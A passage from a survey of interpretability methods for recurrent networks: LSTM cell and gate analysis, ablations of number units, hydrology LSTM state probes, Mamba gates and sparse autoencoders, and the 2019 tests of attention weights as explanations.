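2. The tool finds every cell that is at or above the threshold at each word of the selection. For a selection from word $a$ to word $b$, this is the set $\{k: h_{t,k}\ge\ell \text{ for all } a\le t\le b\}$.
3. It then looks through the data for other stretches in which many of the same cells are on, and displays the 50 best matches.

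Suppose that over a two-word selection cell A has the values 0.5 and 0.6, cell B has 0.4 and 0.1, and cell C has 0.7 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.3, the set contains A and C. A stretch of text where both cells stay on would rank above one where only A does. The user can also require the cells to be off just before or after the selection, which removes cells that are on most of the time.

When the creators selected "a very marked improvement" in a model of newspaper text, all the matches in their example were other noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting a verb phrase mostly returned verb phrases. Although the model was trained only to predict the next word, these results suggested that it had also learned to distinguish types of phrase.

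They write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis", so they did not treat the matches as proof and ran a separate analysis on every multi-word phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. The on-off patterns were enough to separate noun phrases from verb phrases. This answers the objection that the example was cherry-picked, but it doesn't show that the model uses the distinction when it predicts a word.

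In 2016, the tool's creators already found networks with more than 500 hidden values hard to analyse as a whole, and automatic filtering made the results harder to interpret. The tool barely depends on LSTMs. It needs a vector for each position in a sequence, and its creators worked mainly with cell states because they found these easier to use than hidden states.

### A single unit for sentiment

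The best-known readable unit came from a much larger network. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the LSTM, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had 4,096 units in one layer, and training took about a month on four graphics processors. They found the unit by using simple classifiers rather than by looking at coloured text. They fitted the classifiers to the network's final state, with a penalty that favours small sets of units, and inspected which units contributed most on various data sets.

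One unit corresponded to sentiment. A single cut-off on its value separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. This unit therefore contained nearly all the information about sentiment that a simple classifier could extract from the network.

Unlike Karpathy and colleagues, Radford and colleagues also intervened on the unit, holding it at +1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were positive at +1 and negative at −1, though the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suspect that this is because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

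A concept could also have been spread over many units. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates may have prevented this, because each gate multiplies a single cell. Suppose two cells contain 3 and 1, and the network stores sentiment as their sum (4) and another quantity as their difference (2). To erase sentiment and keep the other quantity, the network would have to change the cells to 1 and −1. A forget gate can't turn 1 into −1, because it only multiplies by values between 0 and 1. If each quantity had its own cell, the network could erase sentiment with a gate at 0 and keep the other with a gate at 1.

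If this is right, gates make single units easier to interpret, and even a method that doesn't analyze gates would depend on them for its good results. Radford and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility. They also mention that word2vec, which represents words as vectors without using gates, produces small groups of dimensions tied to particular tasks. Convolutional networks have interpretable units but no gates, so gating can't be the only cause.

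### Gate statistics and diagnostic classifiers

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) tried Karpathy and colleagues' methods on a 15-unit GRU, whose small size favoured these methods. The network was trained to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time.

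Hupkes and colleagues could display all 15 units at once, and two of them changed sharply whenever the network should have switched from adding to subtracting. One of the two had hardly any influence on the output layer. They could not determine from the picture whether the network was computing the switch, because a unit can follow a pattern perfectly without directly contributing to the answer.

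They also repeated the saturation plots. They found that some units acted as a memory much of the time, and that a few did so more often in longer expressions, but they describe such results as "not easy to interpret". The plots are also hard to compare between papers. An update gate near 1 keeps the old state in their version of the GRU equations but replaces it in Karpathy and colleagues' version, so a dot in the same corner of the two plots has opposite meanings.

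More broadly, they objected to reading single cells at all. Doing so misses information that the network spreads over several cells, and a cell that does several jobs is hard to interpret. They also compared the work to searching for a needle in a haystack, because a person can't check many cells on many examples.

Their alternative was the diagnostic classifier, a probing classifier that tests a specific hypothesis about a computation. After the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), a network that solves the innermost bracket first should hold 2 − 3 = −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained one simple linear model to predict the bracket values from the GRU's state at each step, and another to predict the running totals. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predicted running totals correlated with the actual ones at 0.95, and the predicted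 bracket values with the actual ones at 0.52.

The network was therefore probably keeping something close to a running total, although the fit was poor on expressions that nest towards the right. The classifier could find the total even if no single unit held it. Like the plots, however, the classifier shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

Hupkes and colleagues did not settle what role the gates play. A linear model is a reasonable tool for analyzing the hidden state because the output layer also applies a linear function to it. The network uses a gate's value only after a multiplication and a non-linear function, so a classifier for gates may have to be more complex. A more complex classifier might find features that the network never uses.

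### Switching cells off

Removing a cell and measuring the damage tests whether the network relies on it, which plots and classifiers do not. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, combined such tests with a new way of ranking cells. They isolated each cell of a trained LSTM, kept its weights, and fed it a sudden jump and a sine wave, as an engineer might test a circuit. They recorded how strongly and how quickly each cell responded, then removed cells from the network one at a time to check whether those that responded more strongly mattered more.

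They did this for networks of 128 cells trained on four kinds of data. In a network that forecast carbon dioxide levels, removing a cell hurt performance more if the cell responded strongly to the sine wave. In one that classified the structure of proteins, the average error stayed about the same whichever cell they removed, so even a clear plot of a single cell would have explained very little. They also trained networks of different sizes and found that the size of a typical cell's response was roughly inversely proportional to the number of cells. Researchers may therefore learn less from single cells as networks grow.

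Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found a case where two individual units mattered a great deal for subject-verb agreement. They studied a language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They tested it on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the verb must agree with "boys" although "car" is closer. They counted the model as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test.

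Units 776 and 988 were the only units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the harder sentences, in which a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between it and the verb. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash means a drop of less than ten points.

| Sentences | Intact model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets …" | 100 | – | – |
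| "The boy near the cars greets …" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "The boys near the car greet …" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. The effect of unit 988 did not show up in the average over real text, so Lakretz and colleagues could find it only with purpose-built sentences. The main results held when they retrained the same kind of model with different starting weights and settings.

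Having found the units by ablation, Lakretz and colleagues used plots of the gates to work out how they operated. For a singular subject, unit 988 has to go through these steps:

1. At the subject, the forget gate is near 0 and the input gate is open, so the cell clears its old content and stores "singular".
2. Over the following words, the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0. This makes $c_t\approx c_{t-1}$, and a noun such as "cars" cannot overwrite the content.
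3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored number reaches the output layer.

The plots matched this scheme, except that the input gate did not close completely on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

Another unit, number 1150, controls the gates of units 776 and 988. Its activity rises between a subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even when another clause with its own verb separates the two. Compared with other connections to the same gates, its weights to the forget gates are extremely high and its weights to the input gates are extremely negative. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the two cells keep what they have stored. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes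 the gates the other way, and the cells are ready for a new subject.

The evidence here is much stronger than for the quotation cell, because Lakretz and colleagues measured the effect of removing each unit instead of selecting examples by eye. They did not intervene on the gates, so their account of the gates rests on plots and weights. But the plots explain a result that the ablations had already established, and the LSTM equations specify what each gate does to its cell.

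The study also shows that the two clear units don't fully explain how the network tracks number. Removing either one did little harm to performance on short sentences, because the network also stores number in a more distributed way. Ten other units carry the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Removing these ten together harmed performance on the short sentences significantly more than removing ten random units.

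For the same reason, a forget gate near 0 means one cell has lost its content, but another cell may still hold the information. Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the two number units were almost always right, even when the network chose the wrong verb, possibly because the other ten units interfered. In those cases, someone who watched only the two units would have predicted the wrong output.

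### Did anyone refute the practice?

While transformers were overtaking LSTMs, Hupkes and colleagues argued that plots of cells missed distributed information and did not scale to large networks, though they thought the plots gave intriguing clues. They did not find that the plots were false, or that a network that had learned nothing could produce equally good ones. The main studies of LSTM units from 2016 to 2019 did not refute the method either, though a refutation may exist elsewhere. The ablations by Lakretz and colleagues largely supported the idea that single cells can have clear functions.

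The equivalent of the randomization tests would be to plot the cells of an untrained LSTM and ask people whether they see the same kinds of pattern. Karpathy and colleagues did not report such a comparison, so their work doesn't show how many cells would look interpretable by chance.

The history of these LSTM methods fits the dependence explanation better than the histories of deconvolution and feature visualization do, because no comparable flaw had been found in them before LSTMs lost their lead. Model growth remains another possible explanation, because researchers who stayed with LSTMs were also replacing inspection by eye with automatic searches, such as Radford and colleagues' classifiers and Lakretz and colleagues' exhaustive ablation.

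Research on LSTM units also continued after BERT. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), published a year and a half later, built on the findings about number and syntax units. It compared an LSTM with people, which was a reason to study the LSTM regardless of which model performed best.

### What needs gates and what needs only units

Little of the work on LSTMs in these years required gates:

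| Practice | What the network must have |
|---|---|
| Saturation plots (Karpathy and colleagues) | Gates |
| Plots of gates over a sentence (Lakretz and colleagues) | Gates |
| Responses to a jump or a sine wave (Hasani and colleagues) | Units that keep a state over time |
| Text coloured by one cell (Karpathy and colleagues) | A unit with a value at each position |
| Matching of on-off patterns (*LSTMVis*) | A vector at each position |
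| Fixing a unit's value (Radford and colleagues) or setting it to zero (Lakretz and colleagues) | A unit that researchers can overwrite |
| Diagnostic classifiers (Hupkes and colleagues) | Activations of any kind |

Only the procedures in the first two rows depend on gates. A researcher can use the same few lines of code as for an LSTM to colour text by the activation of a unit in a transformer's feed-forward layer, or to set that unit to zero.

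However, the results can mean something different in a transformer, as probe results can. If an LSTM's quotation cell is still on 200 characters after the opening mark, it shows memory, whereas a transformer unit that is on at the same place may have just received the information through attention. Reading such coloured passages as memory therefore depends on the network being recurrent.

Gate plots themselves remain possible in later gated recurrent models and in fields such as hydrology that kept using LSTMs.

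## Gate and state analysis where recurrent models survived or returned

Hydrologists kept using the LSTM. *A Deep State Space Model for Rainfall-Runoff Simulations* (2025) describes it as still the best architecture for predicting river flow from weather, unsurpassed even by transformers. Gates also returned to language models with Mamba and several related designs. In both fields, however, researchers have mostly studied the recurrent state and paid little attention to the gates. This suggests that researchers did not stop plotting gates only because their networks no longer had any.

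### Snow and soil moisture in LSTM cells

A river's flow depends on how much water its basin holds as snow, soil moisture and groundwater, and conventional hydrological models keep a running total for each store. The value in an LSTM cell also rises and falls over time, so a hydrologist can ask whether it tracks one of these stores. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *NeuralHydrology*, partly because many hydrologists distrust a model that gives good predictions for the wrong reasons.

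Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM with 10 cells for each of two American river basins. Each network received a year of daily weather and predicted the river's flow on the last day. In one basin, 56% of precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing, and in the other none did. The networks received no data on snow or soil moisture. The researchers had no measurements of these water stores either, so they correlated each cell's value over time with the stores simulated by an established hydrological model. In both basins, several cells correlated highly with the simulated soil and groundwater stores, and in the snowy basin some also followed the simulated snowpack.

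They then used integrated gradients to examine the cell that matched the snowpack best. This method averages the gradient over many inputs between a baseline (here all zeros) and the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. If a cell's value is $x^2$ and the input goes from 0 to 3, the gradient $2x$ averages 3, so the attribution is 3 × 3 = 9, the full change in the cell. For the snow cell, precipitation had a positive influence and solar radiation a negative one, and the weather mattered only at temperatures around or below freezing. A real snowpack behaves similarly, but they showed only one example from the test period.

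Integrated gradients also measured how far back the weather affected the predicted flow. In the snowy basin, this was less than about 20 days in summer but 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, which reaches back to the beginning of winter. A saturation plot of the forget gates can't show this, and integrated gradients also works on models without gates.

The evidence for individual cells is weaker. Snow follows a strong yearly cycle, so any cell that tracks the seasons will correlate with it to some extent, and Kratzert and colleagues did not remove cells to test whether the predictions got worse. They also could not explain why cells followed the groundwater store more closely in the basin where groundwater contributes less to the flow. *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) made a similar comparison and found that LSTM features corresponded to snowpack and soil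 water, but that the agreement was "not very high".

### From single cells to the whole state

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (2022), Lees, Reece and colleagues trained one LSTM on 669 catchments in Great Britain and stopped looking for single cells that each stored a process. They argue that an LSTM need not use one cell per process and could equally store soil moisture as the difference between two cells. They also used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages it to store the same information in several places. Hupkes and colleagues had raised the same objection to interpreting single cells in language research five years earlier.

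Lees and colleagues therefore fitted a linear probe to all 64 cell values at once:

$$\hat s_t=\beta_0+\beta_1c_{1,t}+\dots+\beta_{64}c_{64,t}$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the estimated soil moisture or snow depth on day $t$. The targets came from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of past land conditions. For four layers of soil, the median correlation across catchments was between 0.77 and 0.90. For snow, it was 0.84 in the 33 catchments with significant snowfall. Lees and colleagues write that the probe therefore describes 84% of the variance in snow depth, but a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to about 71%.

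To check that the match was specific, they refitted the soil probes with cell states from a different catchment and with states from 180 days earlier or later. The table lists the correlations.

| Soil depth | Matching states | Another catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

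The third column is surprisingly high. Much of Britain gets wet and dries out at the same time, so a probe can estimate a catchment's soil moisture fairly well from the LSTM's state for another catchment. The large drop in the last column is better evidence, because it means that the cells hold information about the recent weather as well as the time of year. If they held only the time of year, a half-year shift would hardly matter, since it turns a yearly wave upside down and a refitted probe could reverse its weights to compensate.

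Neither control uses an untrained LSTM. Its cells would also accumulate past weather, and ERA5-Land calculates soil moisture from weather, so a probe might recover part of the signal from a network that had learned nothing. The early work on language had the same gap, since nobody had counted how many cells look readable by chance.

Hydrologists analysed gates in at least one study, another from 2019 by Kratzert's group, which Lees and colleagues describe. It used an LSTM variant whose input gate gives a fixed description of each catchment, and the gate values grouped catchments that behave alike. This shows how the network classifies catchments rather than how it retains information, which Karpathy and colleagues had used gate values to study.

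### Gates that measure water

Some hydrologists have since changed the LSTM so that its state has a physical meaning by design. In a mass-conserving LSTM, the cells hold water, and the gates can only divide it up. For a single store that receives all the rain $x_t$, the update is roughly

$$m_t=c_{t-1}+x_t,\qquad \text{released}=o_t\,m_t,\qquad c_t=(1-o_t)\,m_t$$

If the store holds 10 mm of water, 4 mm of rain falls and the output gate is 0.25, the store releases 3.5 mm and keeps 10.5 mm. The gate value is the fraction of the water that leaves that day, a much clearer meaning than any gate has in a language model.

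Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, built such a network for a mountainous watershed in Colorado, with a separate set of stores for each square of a map. They trained it only on river flow. Its predictions at the outlet were competitive with those of other models, and its cell states rose and fell much as soil moisture does. But in winter it removed water from the system that should have stayed as snow until the spring melt. The flow predictions alone would not have revealed this fault, so inspecting the state was useful, as deconvolution was for AlexNet's first layers. Wang and colleagues did not assign a separate meaning to each number in the state.

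State analysis has thus continued in hydrology for as long as LSTMs have been used there, as the dependence explanation predicts. But hydrologists also had two advantages over language researchers. They could compare a cell with an independent daily record of a known physical quantity, while no such record exists of what a language model should store. Their networks are also often tiny. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) chooses among LSTMs with only one to five states for each catchment.

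### The LSTM update and its successors

The gates that returned to language models are not the LSTM's gates. In the standard LSTM equations, which *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) also uses for streamflow, a forget gate depends on the current input and on the layer's previous hidden state:

$$f_t=\sigma(W_xx_t+W_hh_{t-1}+b),\qquad c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t$$

A simplified version of the newer recurrences is

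$$\alpha_t=\sigma(w\cdot x_t+b),\qquad S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_tq_t$$

The model computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ from the current input, as in attention. The factor $\alpha_t$ corresponds to the forget gate, and $v_tk_t^{\top}$ to the new material $i_tg_t$. The query corresponds roughly to the output gate, since it determines what is read from the state.

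Suppose the state is empty and the model stores the value (2, 3) under the key (1, 0). At the next step it stores (4, 1) under the key (0, 1), with $\alpha=0.5$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The query (0, 1) now returns (4, 1), and the query (1, 0) returns (1, 1.5), half of what the model first stored.

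This matrix is harder to read than a row of LSTM cells. Rotating all the keys and queries by the same angle could change every entry of the matrix while leaving the outputs the same. The entries therefore have no fixed meaning, and a plot of one entry over a sentence could look different in two models that compute the same thing. An LSTM's cells can't be rotated this way, because each cell has its own gates and passes through its own tanh. Radford and colleagues suggested that this is why sentiment ended up in a single unit.

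The newer gate also leaves out $h_{t-1}$. The model can compute every gate without the previous state, so training can process all positions at once. But a layer's gates can't depend on what that layer has stored. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, one unit kept the gates of two others closed until the verb arrived. A layer of the newer kind could do this only if an earlier layer had already computed that the verb was still to come and included this in $x_t$.

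The designs differ in how closely they follow this pattern. Gated linear attention is close to the simplified recurrence. Gated DeltaNet also removes part of the value stored under a key before writing the new one. Some hybrid language models combine Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention. xLSTM is a direct revision of the LSTM. Other researchers have added gates to attention itself.

| Design | What it stores | What the gates do |
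|---|---|---|
| LSTM | One number per cell | Separate gates keep, write and reveal |
| Mamba | Several numbers per channel | One step size controls both forgetting and writing |
| Gated linear attention | A matrix | A separate forget factor for each dimension of the key |
| Gated DeltaNet | A matrix | One forget factor, and a write strength that also erases |
| xLSTM (matrix version) | A matrix | A forget gate, and an exponential input gate that can exceed 1 |
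| Attention with a forget gate | All past positions | Reduces the weight of older positions |
| Attention with an output gate | All past positions | Scales what a head passes on, down to almost nothing |

Karpathy's cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9 would make no sense for an input gate that can exceed 1. For Mamba they would make sense only after a conversion. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, describe its step size $\Delta_t$ as the quantity that determines how strongly a new input updates the state. If $z_t$ is the weighted sum that Mamba computes from the current input, then $\Delta_t=\ln(1+e^{z_t})$. A number in the state with a learned decay rate $\lambda$ keeps this fraction of its old value:

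$$e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}=\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{z_t}}\right)^{\lambda}=\sigma(-z_t)^{\lambda}$$

For $\lambda=1$ this is exactly an LSTM-style forget gate. When $z_t=-2.2$, a number with $\lambda=1$ keeps 90% of its value, while one with $\lambda=16$ keeps about 19%. The same $\Delta_t$ can therefore preserve one part of a channel and mostly erase another, but anyone with the weights can calculate which. Gate analysis is still possible in Mamba, and in some ways as well defined as it was in 2015.

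### Reading Mamba as if it were attention

Researchers have more often rewritten Mamba in terms that suit transformer methods, as *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* did with its attention-style grids. In the one-number version given earlier, each weight in the grid is the product of how strongly the model wrote an input to the state, the forget factors since that input arrived, and how strongly the model reads the state.

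The grid therefore includes the gates, but multiplied together, so it doesn't show their separate values. A weight of 0.1 could mean that the model kept only a tenth of the stored value and read it at full strength ($1\times0.1\times1$), or that it kept the whole value and read it at a tenth of full strength ($0.1\times1\times1$). In the first case, most of the information is gone from that part of the state, while in the second a later position could still retrieve it. A gate plot would distinguish the two cases, but it can't show which inputs contributed to an output, as the grid does.

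Mohan and colleagues use these grids to look for places where Mamba's performance suffers. They average the grids, derive an importance score for each position, and use the scores to combine the hidden states into a single vector. They also decompose the weights of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Layer 20 scored 813 on their measure of how much the output changes when a part is removed, while the layers on either side each scored 1. They attribute much of this effect to the bias in the formula for the gate $\Delta_t$.

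To fix this, they multiplied part of the layer's activations by 5 and another part by 2. This raised the smallest model's average on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, from 72.6% to 78.3%, and the average gain over seven recurrent and related models was 8.27%. Other figures are hard to reconcile. The text gives an average improvement of 23.32% for Mamba over six benchmarks, yet describes 17.5% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, as the biggest gain. A separate table lists the same IFEval accuracy, 72.5%, with and without steering.

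The "Delta-sensitive subspaces" are also less closely linked to the gate than their name suggests. Mohan and colleagues selected them by how much their activations varied across a large body of text, not by measuring $\Delta_t$, and 668 of 768 qualified. They amplified 590, more than three quarters of the total. They also retrained Mamba with several changes meant to remove the bottleneck. The retrained model did better on long texts, but they did not test the changes separately, so the improvement can't confirm that the bottleneck was the cause.

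### Comparing features in Mamba and a transformer

Paulo and colleagues had already found in 2024 that three transformer techniques mostly worked on recurrent models. A more recent comparison asks whether the two kinds of model also represent the same things. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, took activations from the middle of Mamba-130m and of Pythia-70m, a small transformer, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. A sparse autoencoder rewrote each model's activations as features. For every Mamba feature they then looked for the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens, measured by

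$$J=\frac{\text{tokens where both are active}}{\text{tokens where at least one is active}}$$

Nagaraj and colleagues counted a pair as aligned if $J$ was above 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's features passed, but the highest value for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and share 58 of them, $J$ is 58/142, or 0.41, so even the best match leaves much of each feature's activity unexplained. They chose the cut-off from the observed range and left a comparison with random pairs to future work. That comparison matters because two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would also reach 0.35 by chance. The 99.98% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the features are active.

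The dictionaries also had different sizes. Nagaraj and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder with 32,768 features for Pythia, but had to train their own for Mamba, with 12,288 features. The larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more candidates to match, which could inflate the alignment. The smaller one may force unrelated things into the same feature, which weakens their other finding. They found a Mamba feature that responded to web addresses, hyphens and table timestamps, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the timestamps. They suspect that Mamba's limited state causes such mixtures, but acknowledge that the smaller dictionary could too.

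Nagaraj and colleagues found a Mamba feature that was active only on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. Based on where such features are active, they suggest that the features reset the recurrent state. A reset would appear as a large $\Delta_t$ and a forget factor near 0 at the heading. Plotting those values would test the suggestion, much as Lakretz and colleagues used gate plots to check how their number units cleared old content.

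### Whether gate analysis returned

Some researchers still study the gate itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) does so in models of financial data, though its background section draws on sparse autoencoders and related ideas from recent language-model research. Other such studies may exist, but the work described here relies mainly on attention-style grids, steering and sparse autoencoders. Gate analysis did not regain its former role when gates returned, and methods developed or popularized on transformers mostly replaced it.

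Ordinary transformers have no forget gates to plot, but Mamba does have gates, and people who study it usually choose another method. This suggests that missing gates aren't the only reason gate analysis declined. The comparison is imperfect because matrix-valued states and gates that depend only on the input make the newer models less suited to this analysis. Still, $\Delta_t$ is an ordinary number that researchers can plot for every position in a text.

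Researchers once saw the gates and cells of recurrent models as open to interpretation, but Mohan and colleagues call Mamba more opaque than transformers because it lacks the explicit neurons and attention heads that transformer researchers are used to. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, also rates Mamba as less interpretable at the component level, but these are one person's ratings, and Singh notes that they mainly reflect the available tools and theory. Barez and colleagues list transferring interpretability methods beyond transformers as one of the field's open problems.

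Analysis of the state is older than analysis of the gates and has lasted better. Barez and colleagues recount that Elman studied the hidden states of a simple recurrent network in 1991, six years before the LSTM added gates to such networks. Hydrologists made a similar shift, from single cells to probes, even though their networks had gates throughout.

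## Attention weights as explanations in recurrent models

Gate plots fell out of use without a known refutation, but in 2019 several groups tested attention weights as explanations and found serious problems. Most of the tests used small models in which attention averaged the hidden states of a recurrent network, and the recurrent network caused much of the trouble.

### From a high weight to a reason

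The typical model in the dispute contains a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of LSTMs that process the text in opposite directions. At each word $t$, the model joins their two hidden states into one vector $h_t$. The attention layer gives each vector a score $e_t$, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$, and computes a weighted average $c$:

$$e_t=v^{\top}\tanh(W_1h_t+W_2q),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k\exp(e_k)},\qquad c=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$$

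The model learns $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ during training. The query $q$ might represent a question about the text. If the model only classifies a single text, $q$ is a learned constant or is omitted. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A final layer then computes the prediction from $c$.

Suppose that such a model classifies a film review as negative and gives the largest weight to "waste". It was common to conclude that this word had caused the prediction. The inference needs three premises:

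1. The final layer receives information about the text only through $c$.
2. A hidden state with a higher weight has more influence on the prediction.
3. The hidden state $h_t$ stands for word $t$.

In these classifiers, the final layer depends on the text only through $c$. But a higher weight doesn't always mean more influence, because influence also depends on the states. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes as much to the average as a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 2.5. If all the states are alike, changing the weights doesn't change the average.

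Reading attention weights as explanations assumes that each hidden state represents its own word. People seldom stated this assumption, and it is only roughly true in a recurrent network. *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models* (2019), citing Bahdanau and colleagues, describes each state as a summary of all the words before and after it, with an emphasis on nearby ones.

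For example, suppose a recurrent model's state is a single number that follows $h_t=0.9\,h_{t-1}+x_t$. In "A great film overall.", the input is 1 for "great" and 0 for every other token, including the full stop, so the five states are 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If the attention layer puts all its weight on the full stop, its output $c$ is 0.73, which comes entirely from "great". A heatmap of the weights would shade only the full stop.

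Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that an LSTM classifier for Yelp reviews put 28.6% of its attention weight on punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the text. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 34.0% and 10.5%. They suspect that each hidden state summarizes the whole context instead of describing its own word.

### Agreement with gradients

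Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, were among the first to test whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Their models classified the sentiment or topic of texts, detected diagnoses in hospital records, answered questions, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention weights explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

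To test agreement, they computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, while holding the attention weights fixed, and compared its size with the word's attention weight. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four words form six pairs. If the two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

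Jain and Wallace also replaced the LSTM with a simpler "averaging" encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so $h_t$ contains no information about the other words. The model then applies attention as before. The table gives the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients, with a range where the value depended on the predicted class.

| Data set | Task | Bidirectional LSTM | Averaging encoder |
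|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |
| bAbI, task 2 | Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

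On SST, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means the two rankings order about 70% of word pairs the same way, and a $\tau$ of 0.69 means about 85%. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the difference. Every word may influence every hidden state, but a heatmap shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

The gradient formula shows where this matters. If the final layer computes a score $\theta\cdot c$, and the weights stay fixed, then

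$$\frac{\partial(\theta\cdot c)}{\partial x_t}=\sum_s\alpha_s\;\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the input at word $t$. In the averaging encoder, word $t$ affects only its own state, so every term except $s=t$ vanishes, and the gradient is $\alpha_t$ times another factor. Some agreement between weights and gradients is therefore built in. In the LSTM, word $t$ can affect the score through every state, and $\alpha_t$ appears in only one of the terms.

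The contrast on bAbI is less informative than it looks because the averaging encoder, which matched the LSTM fairly well on classification, did much worse on question answering. Its weights on bAbI therefore agree with the gradients of a model that lacks information the task requires. SST is a fairer comparison because Mohankumar and colleagues trained a similar context-free model on it that reached 80.05% accuracy, close to their LSTM's 81.79%.

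Kendall's $\tau$ also has a weakness, which Jain and Wallace acknowledged. It counts every pair of words equally. The average IMDB review has 179 words, which form 15,931 pairs, and most of these are probably between words that hardly matter. Random differences in how two measures rank such words lower the correlation. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and a third measure, the change in the prediction when one word is left out. In the LSTM models, those two generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

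Mohankumar and colleagues nevertheless considered $\tau$ misleading and used Pearson correlation, in which large values count for more. For ordinary LSTMs, they found that attention weights had a correlation with gradients of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, but only 0.16 on bAbI task 2. They trained their own models, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the apparent disagreement on 20 Newsgroups may have come from unimportant words.

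*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a more basic objection from Neely and colleagues (2021). Low agreement between attention weights and another measure counts against attention only if that measure is close to ideal, and Neely and colleagues found that several established measures hardly agree with one another. Correlations alone therefore can't show whether the weights are faithful.

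### Different weights, same prediction

In their second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01.

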